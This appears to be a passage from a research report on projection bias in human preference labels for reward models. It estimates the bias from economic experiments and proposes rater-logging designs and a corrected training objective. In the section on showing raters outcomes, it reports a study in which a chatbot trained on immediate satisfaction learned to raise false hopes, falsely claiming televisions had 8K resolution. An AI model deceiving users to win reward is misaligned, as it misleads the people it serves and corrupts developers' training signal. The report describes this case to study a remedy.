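Correcting labels for projection bias requires a value for α. Developers cannot estimate α from ordinary preference data, however many labels they collect, so most available estimates come from experiments and purchases that economists chose for this purpose.

### Why ordinary labels leave α undetermined

In the formula from Section 3, the log-odds that a rater prefers response A are β[(1 − α)Δu(s) + αΔu(s')]. If raters always judge in the state in which people will use the answer, s and s' are the same and α drops out, so it can't be estimated from these labels, however many there are. If the states differ but nobody recorded them, the developer has only one average per pair of responses from which to estimate at least three unknowns, which are α and Δu in each of two states.

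Recording some of the states may not be enough either. Suppose Read and van Leeuwen had approached only hungry people in the snack experiment. They would have found that 78% chose an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be hungry again, and 42% for a time when they would be full. The 42% might be an accurate forecast of what full people like, or it might reflect a much weaker liking combined with present hunger. The table shows what full people's true taste would have to be for different values of α, using the log-odds formula.

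| If α were | Share of full people who truly prefer the unhealthy snack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.31 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 2% |

Every row fits the hungry people's choices perfectly. Only data from full people choosing for a time when they will be full can distinguish between the rows. Read and van Leeuwen included such a group, and its figure was 26%.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a far more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split a person's behaviour into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions, and showed that many different pairs produce the same behaviour. In one pair the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she gets, while in another she wants the opposite and always chooses what she wants least. Choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve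 the problem, because the absurd pairs are about as simple as the sensible ones.

Estimating the bias therefore requires an assumption from outside the data about when people choose correctly. For projection bias, the usual assumption is that people are right about their tastes in their current state. Loewenstein and colleagues rely on it when they treat the hungry–hungry and full–full groups as showing true preferences. Someone who thought hunger always distorts people's judgement about crisps would reject this assumption and get a different α from the same choices.

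A short list of plausible errors narrows the possibilities, but a few choices can still have several explanations. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together from the routes that simulated diners take through a small town. One diner heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The program infers that she either behaves very erratically or failed to foresee the temptation. Another diner takes a longer route to the café. She may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or she may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

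The inferred preference can reverse depending on which errors the model includes. When a diner ate at the doughnut shop two times out of three, the program still gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, whereas a version that allowed for random error but not temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The program did not include projection bias, which would add another possible explanation for each route.

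### A worked estimate from the snack data

The snack experiment has a crossed design, meaning it varies the state at judgement and the state at use independently. Read and van Leeuwen had 50 employees of Amsterdam firms in each of the four combinations.

| When choosing | When eating | Chose unhealthy snack | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 1.27 |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | −0.32 |
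| Full | Hungry | 56% | 0.24 |
| Full | Full | 26% | −1.05 |

The distance between the two true tastes is 1.27 + 1.05, or 2.32. α is the fraction of that distance by which a mixed group misses the taste it should have predicted:

- hungry people choosing for when they are full: (−0.32 + 1.05) / 2.32 ≈ 0.31
- full people choosing for when they are hungry: (1.27 − 0.24) / 2.32 ≈ 0.44

These estimates combine the original article's percentages with the 2003 definition and the Bradley–Terry model; the article itself does not include them. The rationality parameter β multiplies every log-odds in the table, so it cancels if it is the same in all four groups. Three groups are enough to calculate α, and the fourth serves as a check.

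With groups of 50, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.16 by the usual approximation for a ratio. The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.63 for the hungry choosers and from 0.13 to 0.76 for the full choosers. The difference between the estimates is 0.13, with a standard error of 0.27, so it could easily be due to chance. A single α of 0.38, with a standard error of 0.09, predicts the number of unhealthy choices in every group to within one person. A study would need about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.13.

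Read and van Leeuwen's own analysis supports the same conclusion. In their regression, being hungry at the time of choosing raised the share of unhealthy choices by 0.19, and expecting to be hungry raised it by 0.32. On this scale, α is present hunger's share of the combined effect, 0.19/0.51, or 0.37. They found no interaction between the two kinds of hunger, as we would expect if a single α applied.

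The article's figures are slightly inconsistent. The 42% and 56% used here follow from its text, but 44% and 54% follow from its table of people who later changed their minds, a difference of one person in each mixed group. With the table's figures, the two estimates rise to 0.35 and 0.48. One person can move the estimate by about 0.04, so the second decimal place is unreliable.

A crossed design works only if the state changes which option people prefer, or by how much. If hungry and full people liked the snacks equally, the distance in the denominator would be zero and α would be undefined. In an earlier version of their article, Loewenstein and colleagues prove that projection bias doesn't make people change their plans in such a case. In their smoking example, a student who underestimates only the harm to her health will still stop after graduation as planned, while one who underestimates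 the craving may not. Choices therefore show when people misjudge the relative appeal of options, but may not show when they misjudge how good life will be overall. Preference labels have the same limitation because they record only which option is better.

### What else could look like an α of 0.38

People may choose less consistently when they have to imagine another state. In the Bradley–Terry model, this means a lower β in the two mixed groups. If β in those groups fell to a quarter of its usual value, people with no projection bias would choose the unhealthy snack 43% of the time when they expect to be full when they eat it, and 58% of the time when they expect to be hungry. This fits the observed 42% and 56% about as well as projection bias does.

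The snack data can't separate these explanations because hungry and full people have nearly opposite tastes. About three quarters of one group prefer the unhealthy snack, and about three quarters of the other prefer the healthy one, so a shift towards the other group's taste also brings choices closer to an even split. Options that both groups like, but to different degrees, would separate the explanations. Suppose that 90% of hungry people and 60% of full people prefer a snack, and hungry people choose for when they will be full. With an α of 0.38, about 75% of them would pick it, but with a β of one quarter and no projection, only 53% would.

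β may also depend on the state itself. If full people choose about a fifth less consistently than hungry people, a single α of 0.38 reproduces all four percentages exactly. That model has four unknowns and four figures to fit, so the perfect fit is no evidence for it. But it shows that the gap between 0.31 and 0.44 could be a difference in consistency, even if a larger study found that the gap was real.

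Each person in the experiment made only one choice in advance, so an α of 0.38 might describe everyone or be an average over very different people. If 38% of people took their present tastes to be permanent and the rest predicted perfectly, the mixed groups would choose the unhealthy snack 46% and 58% of the time, which is within the margin of error for groups of 50. Telling the two cases apart would take repeated choices by the same people in different states.

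Li and Zhao (2023), in *Probe*, try to learn each customer's bias from purchase records. Their customer wants one video game and is offered a discounted bundle with a second game, which is worth the extra money only if she will want that game later. They point out that the 2003 formula requires her true future preference, which sales records don't contain, so they replace it with a weighting function that can raise or lower her estimate of the chance that she will want the second game. The resulting model predicts purchases better than earlier methods, but this doesn't prove that the personal parameter measures projection bias, because a customer who is optimistic about how much time she will have for games would also overestimate that chance.

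Wrong beliefs about future states can lead to exactly the same choices as projection bias. A hungry person might predict her tastes perfectly but think there is a 31% chance that she will still be hungry after lunch next week. She would then give a weight of 0.69 to her tastes when full and 0.31 to her tastes when hungry, just as someone with an α of 0.31 would. Read and van Leeuwen told people what time they would return, but left them to work out how hungry they would be. Loewenstein and colleagues note that, for their purposes, it matters little whether people misjudge the change in their state or its effect on their tastes. It would matter to a developer, because telling a rater that the user is well rested corrects a false belief about the user's state but doesn't correct projection.

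### Separating projection from present bias

A week later, the experimenters let people choose again, this time for a snack to eat at once. Judging from the counts of people who changed their minds, about 90% of hungry people and 76% of full people now took an unhealthy snack. These immediate choices can't be treated as the true tastes that the earlier choices should have predicted, because the formula would then give an α of −1.4 for the hungry choosers and 1.9 for the full choosers, and both values are impossible.

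Present bias probably explains most of the change. Read and van Leeuwen illustrate it with a healthy option that brings a benefit of 25 at first and 200 later, and an unhealthy one that brings 100 at first and 100 later. When choosing for now, someone who gives later benefits half weight values the healthy option at 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one at 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the unhealthy one. When she chooses a week ahead, all the benefits come later, so the values are 112.5 and 100, and she prefers the healthy option. She may have this preference even if she knows exactly what she will want when the time comes.

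People whose hunger was the same on both days changed their choices too. The share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 78% to 92% in the group that was hungry both times, and from 26% to 70% in the group that was full both times. These people could predict their later appetite from their current one. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that they demanded more self-control of themselves in the future than they were willing to exercise in the present. People who had planned to eat fruit also seemed more likely to do so, so the immediate choices were not independent of the earlier ones.

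The estimates of 0.31 and 0.44 avoid this problem because they come from comparing only choices made a week ahead. Other studies separate the two biases similarly, by finding something that changes the present state but not the delay.

### Coats ordered on cold days

Field data rarely fall into four neat groups, so economists often use structural estimation. They write an explicit model of how people choose, then look for the tastes and the α that make the model's choices match the real ones. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, did this with mail-order sales of cold-weather items. Unlike the car buyers discussed earlier, catalogue customers can easily reverse their decision, so they choose once when they order and again after the parcel arrives.

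Returns reveal some, but not all, of the mistakes that projection bias causes. Suppose a coat costs $100 and is worth $20 more on a freezing day than on average over the winter. A customer with an α of 0.4 who orders on a freezing day overvalues the coat by $8, so she buys it if its true value to her is above $92. If it arrives in ordinary weather and costs $5 to send back, she returns it if its value is below $95. Customers who value it at between $92 and $95 therefore order it and return it, while those who value it at between $95 and $100 keep a coat they should not have ordered.

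Conlin and colleagues found that when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, the probability of a return was 3.95% higher in relative terms. The absolute increase was 0.57 percentage points, or about six more returns per thousand orders. An unbiased customer would have little reason to return more of the things she ordered on cold days, and she should return fewer if a cold day is a sign of more cold to come.

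Like the change in car sales, the change in returns is not enough to estimate α, because it also depends on how much cold weather adds to a coat's appeal and how much a return costs. Conlin and colleagues fitted a structural model to separate the bias from these factors, and their estimates of α range from 0.31 to 0.50. The weather when a customer orders varies partly independently of the weather when they decide whether to keep the item, so the data resemble a crossed design with temperature in place of hunger. If the parcel arrives on another freezing day, a customer with projection bias will overvalue the coat again and probably keep it.

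Present bias does not readily explain the pattern. The customer has to wait for delivery in any weather, and a tendency to order on impulse or to put off a trip to the post office would affect orders made on warm days too. Wrong beliefs are harder to rule out. A customer who takes one freezing day as a sign of a hard winter, and changes her mind when it turns mild, would behave the same way as one who misjudges her future tastes. Cold days might also attract casual customers who return more of everything. Comparing the same customer's orders in different weather would control for this difference between customers, but not for mistaken beliefs about the winter.

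### A gym habit that may not exist

Habits are states that change more slowly. Acland and Levy (2013), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not regularly go to a gym. They offered a randomly chosen group $100 to go twice a week for four weeks. Before and after those four weeks, all participants predicted how often they would go during five later weeks. As a second measure of their expectations, participants also put a price on coupons that would pay them between $1 and $7 for each day they attended in a particular week.

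In Acland and Levy's model, a person goes to the gym on a given day if the benefits outweigh the effort, and a habit adds h dollars of benefit per visit. Before the paid month, a person with projection bias understands that she may form a habit but values it at only (1 − α)h. After the month she has the habit and predicts its effect correctly, so her forecast of her own attendance should rise. If α is 0, she has already allowed for the habit, so forming it should not change her forecast.

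Acland and Levy use the control group to account for present bias. People who overestimate their future willpower will predict too many visits with or without a habit, so this error should be about the same in both groups and in both rounds of predictions. Subtracting the control group's change between rounds from the paid group's change removes the error. Acland and Levy also left a week between the second round of predictions and the first of the five weeks, so that all the visits were still in the future when people made their predictions.

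Participants in both groups predicted far more visits than they made, 2.5 to 5.5 times as many in the first round and 2 to 4 times as many in the second. Both groups lowered their forecasts during the month, perhaps because the term had become busier, but for weeks without coupons the paid group lowered its forecast by 0.39 visits a week less than the control group did. In the structural estimates, about a third of the paid group formed a habit worth $2.60 a visit, while their earlier forecasts implied a habit worth less than $0.25. These amounts imply an α of about 0.9. In the model, the general overprediction arises because people underestimated their future present bias by about two thirds.

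An α of 0.9 is much higher than the catalogue estimates, but imprecise. Acland and Levy say that the catalogue estimates lie within their 95% interval, so it must extend to 0.31 or lower. For weeks when people held a coupon, the forecasts showed no significant sign of the bias. Acland and Levy (2014) later prepared an article for publication under the same title, which has no section on structural estimation and describes the results only as consistent with projection bias.

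It is unclear whether the paid month formed a habit at all. In the later version, it raised attendance over the next two months by 0.188 visits a week, with a standard error of 0.095, which is barely significant. Most of the difference disappeared after the winter break. According to *Comment on "Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance"*, even this result depended on wrongly reported statistics. The correct ones do not confirm that any habit formed, and if none did, people who predicted no habit were right.

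The experiment can't measure α if people formed no habit, because the estimate compares the habit they predicted with the one they formed and would then divide by zero. Even a real increase in attendance might not have been a habit. Acland and Levy mention that people may have discovered that exercise was less unpleasant than they had thought, or made friends at the gym. Failing to foresee such a discovery is different from underestimating a change in one's own tastes.

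### Tired workers and smokers

Tiredness is closer to what raters experience than cold weather or exercise habits are. Kaufmann cites Augenblick and Rabin's (2019) experiment on unpleasant tasks as evidence that people show projection bias about effort. His own model of the student Anna suggests how such experiments can isolate α.

Suppose volunteers decide how many hours they will work on a fixed day next week for a fixed hourly wage. Some decide when fresh and others after h hours of work. If the work gets more unpleasant by the same amount with each hour, the tired volunteers will plan to work αh/(1 − α) fewer hours than the fresh ones. For example, if two hours of work lower the plan by one hour, the bias α is one third. The wage and the size of the hourly increase in unpleasantness cancel out, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how unpleasant the work is. This formula follows from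 Kaufmann's model and is not a published estimate.

Present bias doesn't affect the comparison, because the work and the pay are in the future for both groups. An experimenter could measure it separately by asking equally rested people about work today and work next week. Learning is a more serious problem, since someone who has worked for two hours knows more about how tedious the task is. Asking the same people again the next morning would help separate learning from tiredness, because what they learned should still affect their plans after a night's sleep, while their tiredness should be gone.

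The straight line is an assumption that affects the estimate, as a similar assumption affected Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's estimates from the counting experiment. Varying the wage would help show the true shape of the cost.

Smoking involves larger changes in taste, and Kaufmann cites Levy (2009) and Chaloupka, Levy and White (2019) as studies of such cases. Smoking is a difficult case because either projection bias or present bias could explain the behaviour, as with the student who starts smoking.

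Loewenstein and colleagues provide a model in which the state is a stock of past consumption. Each period, part of the stock fades and recent consumption replaces it, and the larger the stock, the more a person has to consume to feel equally satisfied. If α is 0, she takes full account of how today's consumption will change her later tastes, which economists call a rational habit. If α is 1, she ignores this effect, which they call a myopic habit. One way to distinguish the two would be to announce that cigarettes will become more expensive next year. A smoker with a rational habit should cut down now so that her craving is weaker when the price rises, while one with a myopic habit has no reason to cut down until then.

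A smoker with strong present bias might not cut down in advance either, because she gives next year little weight. The test needs a second measurement, such as whether she would agree to a limit on her own future smoking. A smoker who knows she has present bias may welcome a limit, while one who only underestimates her future cravings sees no need for it. Neither does a smoker who is unaware of her present bias, so a refusal is weak evidence about which bias she has.

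Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) used both kinds of evidence in randomised experiments on social media. People who were temporarily paid to use it less continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests a habit. People also used it substantially less when they could limit their future screen time, which suggests a self-control problem that they partly recognised. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people pay little attention to how habits form, and they estimate from their model that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Ignoring a habit affects choices in much the same way as a high α, so their evidence on habits is consistent with projection bias but does not establish it.

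### One α or several

Three of these sources provide a number for α in people's choices for themselves. The snack figure is the pooled estimate derived above.

| Source | State | α | Why present bias is an unlikely cause | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and van Leeuwen | Hunger | 0.38 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.56) | All choices were for a week later | People may choose more randomly when imagining another state |
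| Conlin and colleagues | Outdoor temperature | 0.31 to 0.50 | The wait for delivery does not depend on the weather | Customers may expect the cold to last |
| Acland and Levy | Gym habit | 0.9 | The control group should have the same present bias | The habit may not exist |

The snack and catalogue estimates agree well, considering how different the decisions were. Both involve states that people have experienced many times, and tiredness is similarly familiar to raters, so a value between 0.3 and 0.5 is a reasonable first guess for tired raters. It is still a guess, because neither study involved tiredness or judging for other people. The gym estimate should be given little weight.

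There is no strong reason to expect α to be the same for every state. Loewenstein and colleagues call a single α too restrictive as a general definition. A single α implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine can imagine thirst no better than addiction. It also rules out the possibility that full people foresee hunger well while hungry people can't foresee being full.

Read and van Leeuwen give reasons why either direction might be harder. People spend little time in intense states such as strong curiosity or pain, so they may have trouble imagining them from a calm one. Calm states are familiar, but someone in an intense state may be too preoccupied to think about them. Their data can't show which direction is harder for hunger, and what holds for hunger may not hold for tiredness in raters.

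A model that lets α differ for every combination of states can't be tested with a crossed design, because it has as many unknowns as the design produces figures. With two states and one pair of options, the design produces four figures. A model with a single α has three unknowns (two tastes and α), which leaves one figure to test it with. A model with a separate α for each direction has four unknowns, so it fits any result. Adding states doesn't help, because three states give nine figures but also nine unknowns (three tastes and six αs).

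Adding pairs of options does help, because each new pair adds new tastes but no new αs. With two states, two pairs of responses give eight figures for six unknowns, and ten pairs give 40 figures for 22 unknowns. A preference dataset contains thousands of pairs, so a developer who recorded both states could test whether tired and rested raters project equally. This kind of test was not possible in the snack experiment, which had only one choice, between healthy and unhealthy food.

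## Collecting preferences so that the bias can be seen or reduced

A developer collecting new labels can record raters' states, specify whose tastes the labels should reflect, and try to improve the raters' judgements. Nobody appears to have tried all three together on preference labels. Some of the steps involved are supported by experiments on projection bias, some by experiments on other errors, and some only by the reasoning in earlier sections.

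### Naming the user and the situation

The instructions should say whom the rater is judging for and what state that person is in. They might read: "The user has a free morning and wants to understand how her pension is taxed. Choose the answer she would rather have." Ratings of illnesses have a similar weakness when the task doesn't specify these details. According to *It must be awful for them* (2006), the value people give a health condition may depend on who is rating it and on the circumstances of the task.

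For some items, the developer can also ask which answer the rater would rather read right now. Comparing her reply with her forecast of the user's preference shows whether she distinguishes the user's taste from her own. The extra question may do little harm, since stating their own price first did not significantly change people's guesses in the mug experiment. It takes a few seconds to answer, whereas finding out which situations users are really in and writing a description for each takes more work.

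A clear instruction defines what the rater is trying to predict, which we must know to measure her error, but it does not remove projection bias.

### Recording the rater's state

For each label, the developer needs the rater's ID, the local time, the time since the shift began and since the last break, and a list of the items the rater has just seen. For researchers without such records, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest substitutes, such as working out session lengths and gaps from timestamps, or using the share of distressing prompts in a rater's recent work. Logging the information directly takes little effort and is more accurate than using these substitutes.

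Raters should also report how tired and how stressed they are, on a scale from 1 to 5, at the start, middle and end of a session, because five hours of work tires some people more than others. These questions should come between blocks of items, since asking about mood just before a rater labels an item might change the label. How well these reports predict preference labels is unknown.

An employer could use these records to cut the hours of anyone who reports being tired. Raters who suspect this will say they are rested, which makes the data unreliable. The developer could let people skip the questions without losing pay, keep the answers from the managers who assign work, store only broad categories, and delete them after the analysis.

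### Shuffling the items and repeating some

If a vendor sent out short factual prompts in the morning and long emotional ones in the afternoon, most labels on emotional prompts would come from tired raters, and nobody could tell the effect of tiredness from the effect of the topic. Assigning items to sessions at random, and shuffling them within each session, prevents this, but the developer loses the convenience of working through one topic at a time. Shuffling can also put many distressing prompts in a row, so there should be a daily limit on how many each rater sees.

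The same rater should judge a small set of items again several days later, in a different state and with the two answers in a random order. Her lasting tastes and the quality of the answers are the same both times, so they cancel out of the comparison between her two judgments. Half the repeats should start with the tired session and half with the rested one, because otherwise practice or memory could look like an effect of tiredness.

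Repeated comparisons also help with quality control. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose assessing annotators by how consistent they are with themselves, because comparing them with an expert works poorly when people legitimately prefer different answers. Their model assumes that an annotator either considers a comparison carefully or picks at random, so a rater whose tastes change with her state would look careless. The paper also studies bonuses that depend on such checks, which would give raters a reason to remember and repeat their earlier answers. Repeats meant to reveal effects of state should therefore not affect pay.

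### How many repeats are enough

Researchers can measure the effect of tiredness by having each rater judge the same pairs of answers, one brief and one full, early in one shift and late in another, always for the same described user. Some labels will change between the sessions. If tiredness raises the log-odds of choosing the brief answer by d, then under the log-odds formula a share p = σ(d) of those changes will be towards the brief answer in the tired session, however much the rater likes either answer. If tiredness has no effect, the changes will split evenly.

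The question is then the same as whether a coin is fair. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level, the number of changed labels needed is about

[0.98 + 0.84√(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

In the repeat test in Section 5, 32% of labels changed after three days, so dividing the number of changed labels by 0.32 gives the number of repeated comparisons. The last column of the table also allows for differences in how raters react to tiredness. It uses the formula for clustered samples from Section 3, with a guessed correlation of 0.1 between changes by the same rater. All these figures are calculations, not published results.

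| d | Tired raters choosing brief, if rested raters split evenly | Changed labels needed | Repeated comparisons needed, if independent | Raters needed, at 20 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 69% | 52 | 160 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 200 | 620 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 790 | 2,460 | 190 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 3,140 | 9,820 | 760 |

The value of 0.8 comes from the tired-rater example in Section 3, with α at 0.4. Planning for an effect that large would be unwise, because a late session does not tire everyone. If it tires only half the raters, a true change of 0.8 will look like about 0.4. Thirteen people are also too few to represent a workforce.

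A plan for d = 0.4 needs 48 raters and 1,920 labels, or 64 hours of paid work at two minutes per label. Giving each rater 40 pairs instead of 20 would lower the number of raters only to 34 and raise the number of labels to 2,720. With a correlation of 0.1, the plan would need at least 20 raters, however many pairs each one labeled. Using different people in each state would require about 980 independent labels per state instead of 620, because differences between people and pairs would no longer cancel.

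A smaller effect may be worth looking for, depending on the later training. If d is 0.2 and tired raters supply 80% of the labels for a population of users who are tired half the time, the reward shifts by about 0.06 toward brief answers. With a penalty λ of 0.1, a model that initially answered briefly half the time would then do so 65% of the time. A developer using a penalty that weak might think it worth paying for 190 raters to detect the effect.

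The plan so far detects only an effect of the rater's state. To estimate α, raters must also judge each pair for both a tired user and a rested one, so each rater gives four labels per pair. If α is 0.4 and the rater's state changes the log-odds by 0.4, the user's state should change them by 0.6. With 48 raters and 20 pairs each, or 3,840 labels in total, the standard error of α would be about 0.09, roughly the same as in the pooled snack estimate. Different raters should have their sessions on different days, so that one unusually busy day does not account for the whole result. The pairs should come from a large pool because tiredness may matter more for some pairs than for others.

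### Balancing raters or asking people in the user's situation

Once the developer knows raters' states, it can match the mix of states among raters to the mix among expected users. This removes the tilt in the reward but not the shrinkage. To do this, the developer has to survey users' states and collect labels at inconvenient hours. It is better to hire more people for short shifts at different times than to keep the same people working until they are exhausted.

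For some uses, a developer can recruit people who are already in the user's situation. To learn what nurses want from a chatbot at the end of a night shift, it could ask nurses who are just finishing one to choose between answers to their own questions. Projection bias could not affect these choices, because the nurses would be choosing for themselves in their present state. If they judged for other nurses instead, the relevant evidence would be the counting experiment, where predictors in the same state as the workers guessed accurately on average. Recruitment is therefore the step with the most direct evidence on projection bias, although that evidence concerns a dull task and not chatbot answers.

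Recruitment is harder when the situation is a crisis. People in distress may be unable to give careful consent, and those who agree to compare answers then probably differ from those who refuse. Deliberately putting raters under stress is worse, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that studies comparing neutral and induced-stress conditions would need ethical review because they could retraumatise people. They also suggest that psychological support, fair pay and limits on distressing content may make labels more reliable, but add that this does not replace the ethical case for these measures.

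### Asking again after a delay

Loewenstein and colleagues proposed mandatory cooling-off periods for some purchases, and a labelling tool could likewise ask raters to confirm their choices the next day. Michel and Stenzel (2019), in *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies*, analyse such rules in a theoretical model of a firm whose customers may have projection bias. Customers are sometimes in the mood to use the product and sometimes not. Under a mandatory wait, it may be that only customers who are in the mood both before and after the wait buy the product, and they still have to predict how much they will enjoy it. With a right of return, customers decide whether to keep the product once they know what it is worth to them, so they never regret keeping it.

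Neither rule is always better for customers, because the firm changes its price in response. This conclusion does not apply to raters, because nobody sets a price for labels. The distinction between making a second forecast and judging from experience still applies to them.

A second forecast helps only if the rater's state has moved closer to the user's. In the example in Section 3, tired raters chose the brief answer for rested users 45.0% of the time instead of the correct 26.9%, and waiting until morning would remove that error. For tired users, the raters correctly chose the brief answer 73.1% of the time, but the next morning they would choose it only 55.0% of the time. A rater who always works late might also confirm her labels late, when she is just as tired.

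It is better to keep both of a rater's labels, and record the rater's state for each, than to keep only the labels that raters confirm. If the two judgements are independent, the log-odds among confirmed labels are the sum of the log-odds from the two sessions. With −0.2 from the tired session and −1.0 from the rested one, the sum is −1.2, which overstates rested users' true preference of −1. The developer would also discard 48% of the comparisons.

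### Showing raters what happened next

Raters have less to predict if they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that help people choose between three products, restaurants or courses. Only the chatbot can see the details of each option. When training rewards users' satisfaction at the end of the conversation, the chatbot can earn a high reward by raising false hopes. One model wrongly claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a user wanted.

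In Liang and colleagues' alternative, hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user buys and whether it meets the user's needs. The evaluator sees this outcome before judging the conversation. The simulation takes its facts from the product details instead of the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot no longer gets a better judgement by exaggerating. The researchers then had 200 people shop using a chatbot trained in one of the two ways.

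| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The improvement is large, but the experiment did not test projection bias. Its shoppers had fixed requirements and were misled about the products, whereas a person with projection bias may know every fact about a product and still misjudge her future tastes. The training judgements also came from an AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, so the study does not show how human raters would use simulated outcomes.

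To help with projection bias, a simulation would have to show a tired rater how a rested user reacted to the answer. A simulator trained on tired raters' labels might get that reaction wrong in the same direction as the raters. Asking real users after they have used the answer removes the need to predict their reaction, but attribution bias can still affect their ratings. Collecting ratings this way is also slow, since someone who asks how to dispute a tax bill may not know for months whether the advice was good.

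### Prompts to think about adaptation

Health researchers have tried to improve people's forecasts by changing what they think about beforehand. In the 2003 model, underestimating how much one would adapt to a disability is a form of projection bias, so these studies come closest to testing whether a prompt can reduce it. In *Disability and Sunshine*, Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein (2005) tested whether forecasts improve when people are prompted to think about emotional adaptation, or about their tendency to focus too narrowly on one change.

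Asking people to consider adaptation before they make a judgement has had some success. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, asked 359 people to weigh programmes that would save people with paraplegia against programmes that would save healthy people. Half of them first did an exercise about their own ability to adapt, both to bad events in general and to paraplegia. The exercise raised the relative value they placed on saving people who already had paraplegia (p = 0.03) and people who would be newly paralysed (p = 0.05).

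A larger study, *Considering Adaptation in Preference Elicitations* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2005), found that a similar exercise made no significant difference (p = 0.20). Its 1,117 participants valued four conditions, including paraplegia and severe pain, by stating how much of their remaining life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to be healthy. The researchers speculate that the exercise changes people's idea of how an illness feels but not what they would sacrifice to avoid it.

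Those sacrifices need not be mistakes. In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) report on colostomy patients whose moods were similar to those of healthy people. They asked the patients to imagine having ten years to live, and the median patient would have given up 18 months of that time to have normal bowel function again. A prompt that only reminds outsiders how cheerful patients are could make them overlook something the patients still want.

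Asking people to think more broadly corrects some errors but not others. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe studies in which football fans who first thought about what else would occupy them made more moderate predictions of how a win or loss would affect their happiness. That exercise addressed focalism, the tendency to pay too much attention to a single event. For illness, similar exercises made healthy people's estimates even lower, as Section 2 described. A developer might ask tired raters to recall how they read after a good night's sleep, but these studies give little basis for predicting whether that would help.

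### Training raters without supplying the answer

Developers can also teach raters a rule for making comparisons. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this with a simple game in which a vehicle collects coins and drives to a goal. They taught some participants to compare two routes by the points scored along the way, and others to compare them by how far each fell short of the best possible play. Each group had ten people, and both kinds of training brought participants' labels significantly closer to the rule they had been taught (p < 0.01).

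When participants learned a rule in one game and applied it in another, only the points rule still had a significant effect on their labels. People taught the harder rule reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training tired them out. This side effect would be serious in a study of tiredness, so training and labelling should take place on different days.

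Rewording the question takes less effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved labels slightly but significantly towards the points rule, with nine people in each group. In a version of the game with random events, a new wording significantly moved labels towards a rule the researchers had not intended. None of these experiments involved projection bias or chatbot answers, but they show that developers should test even a one-line change to the instructions before using it widely.

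Any method that changes labels can also bias them toward the designer's opinion. Dandekar and colleagues showed participants a single video of a self-driving car, either behaving well or crashing, and then asked them to compare clips of legal driving. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more (46 people per group, p = 0.015). Dandekar and colleagues consider such a video legitimate if it fairly represents how the car drives, but manipulative if someone picked it to get the labels they wanted. By the same standard, raters should be trained with a random sample of real users' choices, not a designer's summary such as "rested people like detail".

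A further check, which nobody seems to have tried, is whether a prompt leaves labels unchanged when rater and user are in the same state. By the definition of projection bias, α has no effect on the prediction in that case, so a prompt that only reduces α should not change those labels on average. In the example above, reducing α from 0.4 to 0.2 would lower the share of tired raters who choose the brief answer for rested users from 45% to 35%, while the share of rested raters would stay at 27%. A prompt that made everyone favour full answers could produce the same fall among tired raters, but it would also lower the rested raters' share from 27% to 20%.

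## Correcting the reward model

How a developer can correct a reward model for projection bias depends on whether the dataset records both the rater's state and the user's, only the user's, or neither. The corrections for these three cases are derived from the 2003 definition of projection bias and the Bradley–Terry model, but nobody appears to have tried them on real preference labels.

### When both states are on record

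To allow for changing tastes, the developer gives the reward model a state as a further input, perhaps a line of text saying that the reader is tired, so that its output is u(response, state). Suppose label i compares responses A and B, the user is in state s_i and the rater is in state s'_i. If Δu_i is Δu for that pair, the log-odds formula from Section 3 becomes

z_i = (1 − α)Δu_i(s_i) + αΔu_i(s'_i).

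β is missing because the scale of u absorbs it, as in ordinary training. If y_i is 1 when the rater picked A and 0 when she picked B, the log-likelihood of all the labels is

log L(u, α) = Σ_i [y_i log σ(z_i) + (1 − y_i) log σ(−z_i)].

Training chooses u and α to maximize this sum. The network has to score each response twice when the two states differ, which roughly doubles the computation for those labels. Afterwards the developer discards the projection term and trains the chatbot on u(response, s) alone.

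As in the snack experiment, labels from matched states reveal tastes, and labels from mismatched states then reveal α. Answers to "Which would you rather read right now?" also help because they involve no forecast, so they enter the sum with z_i = Δu_i(s'_i).

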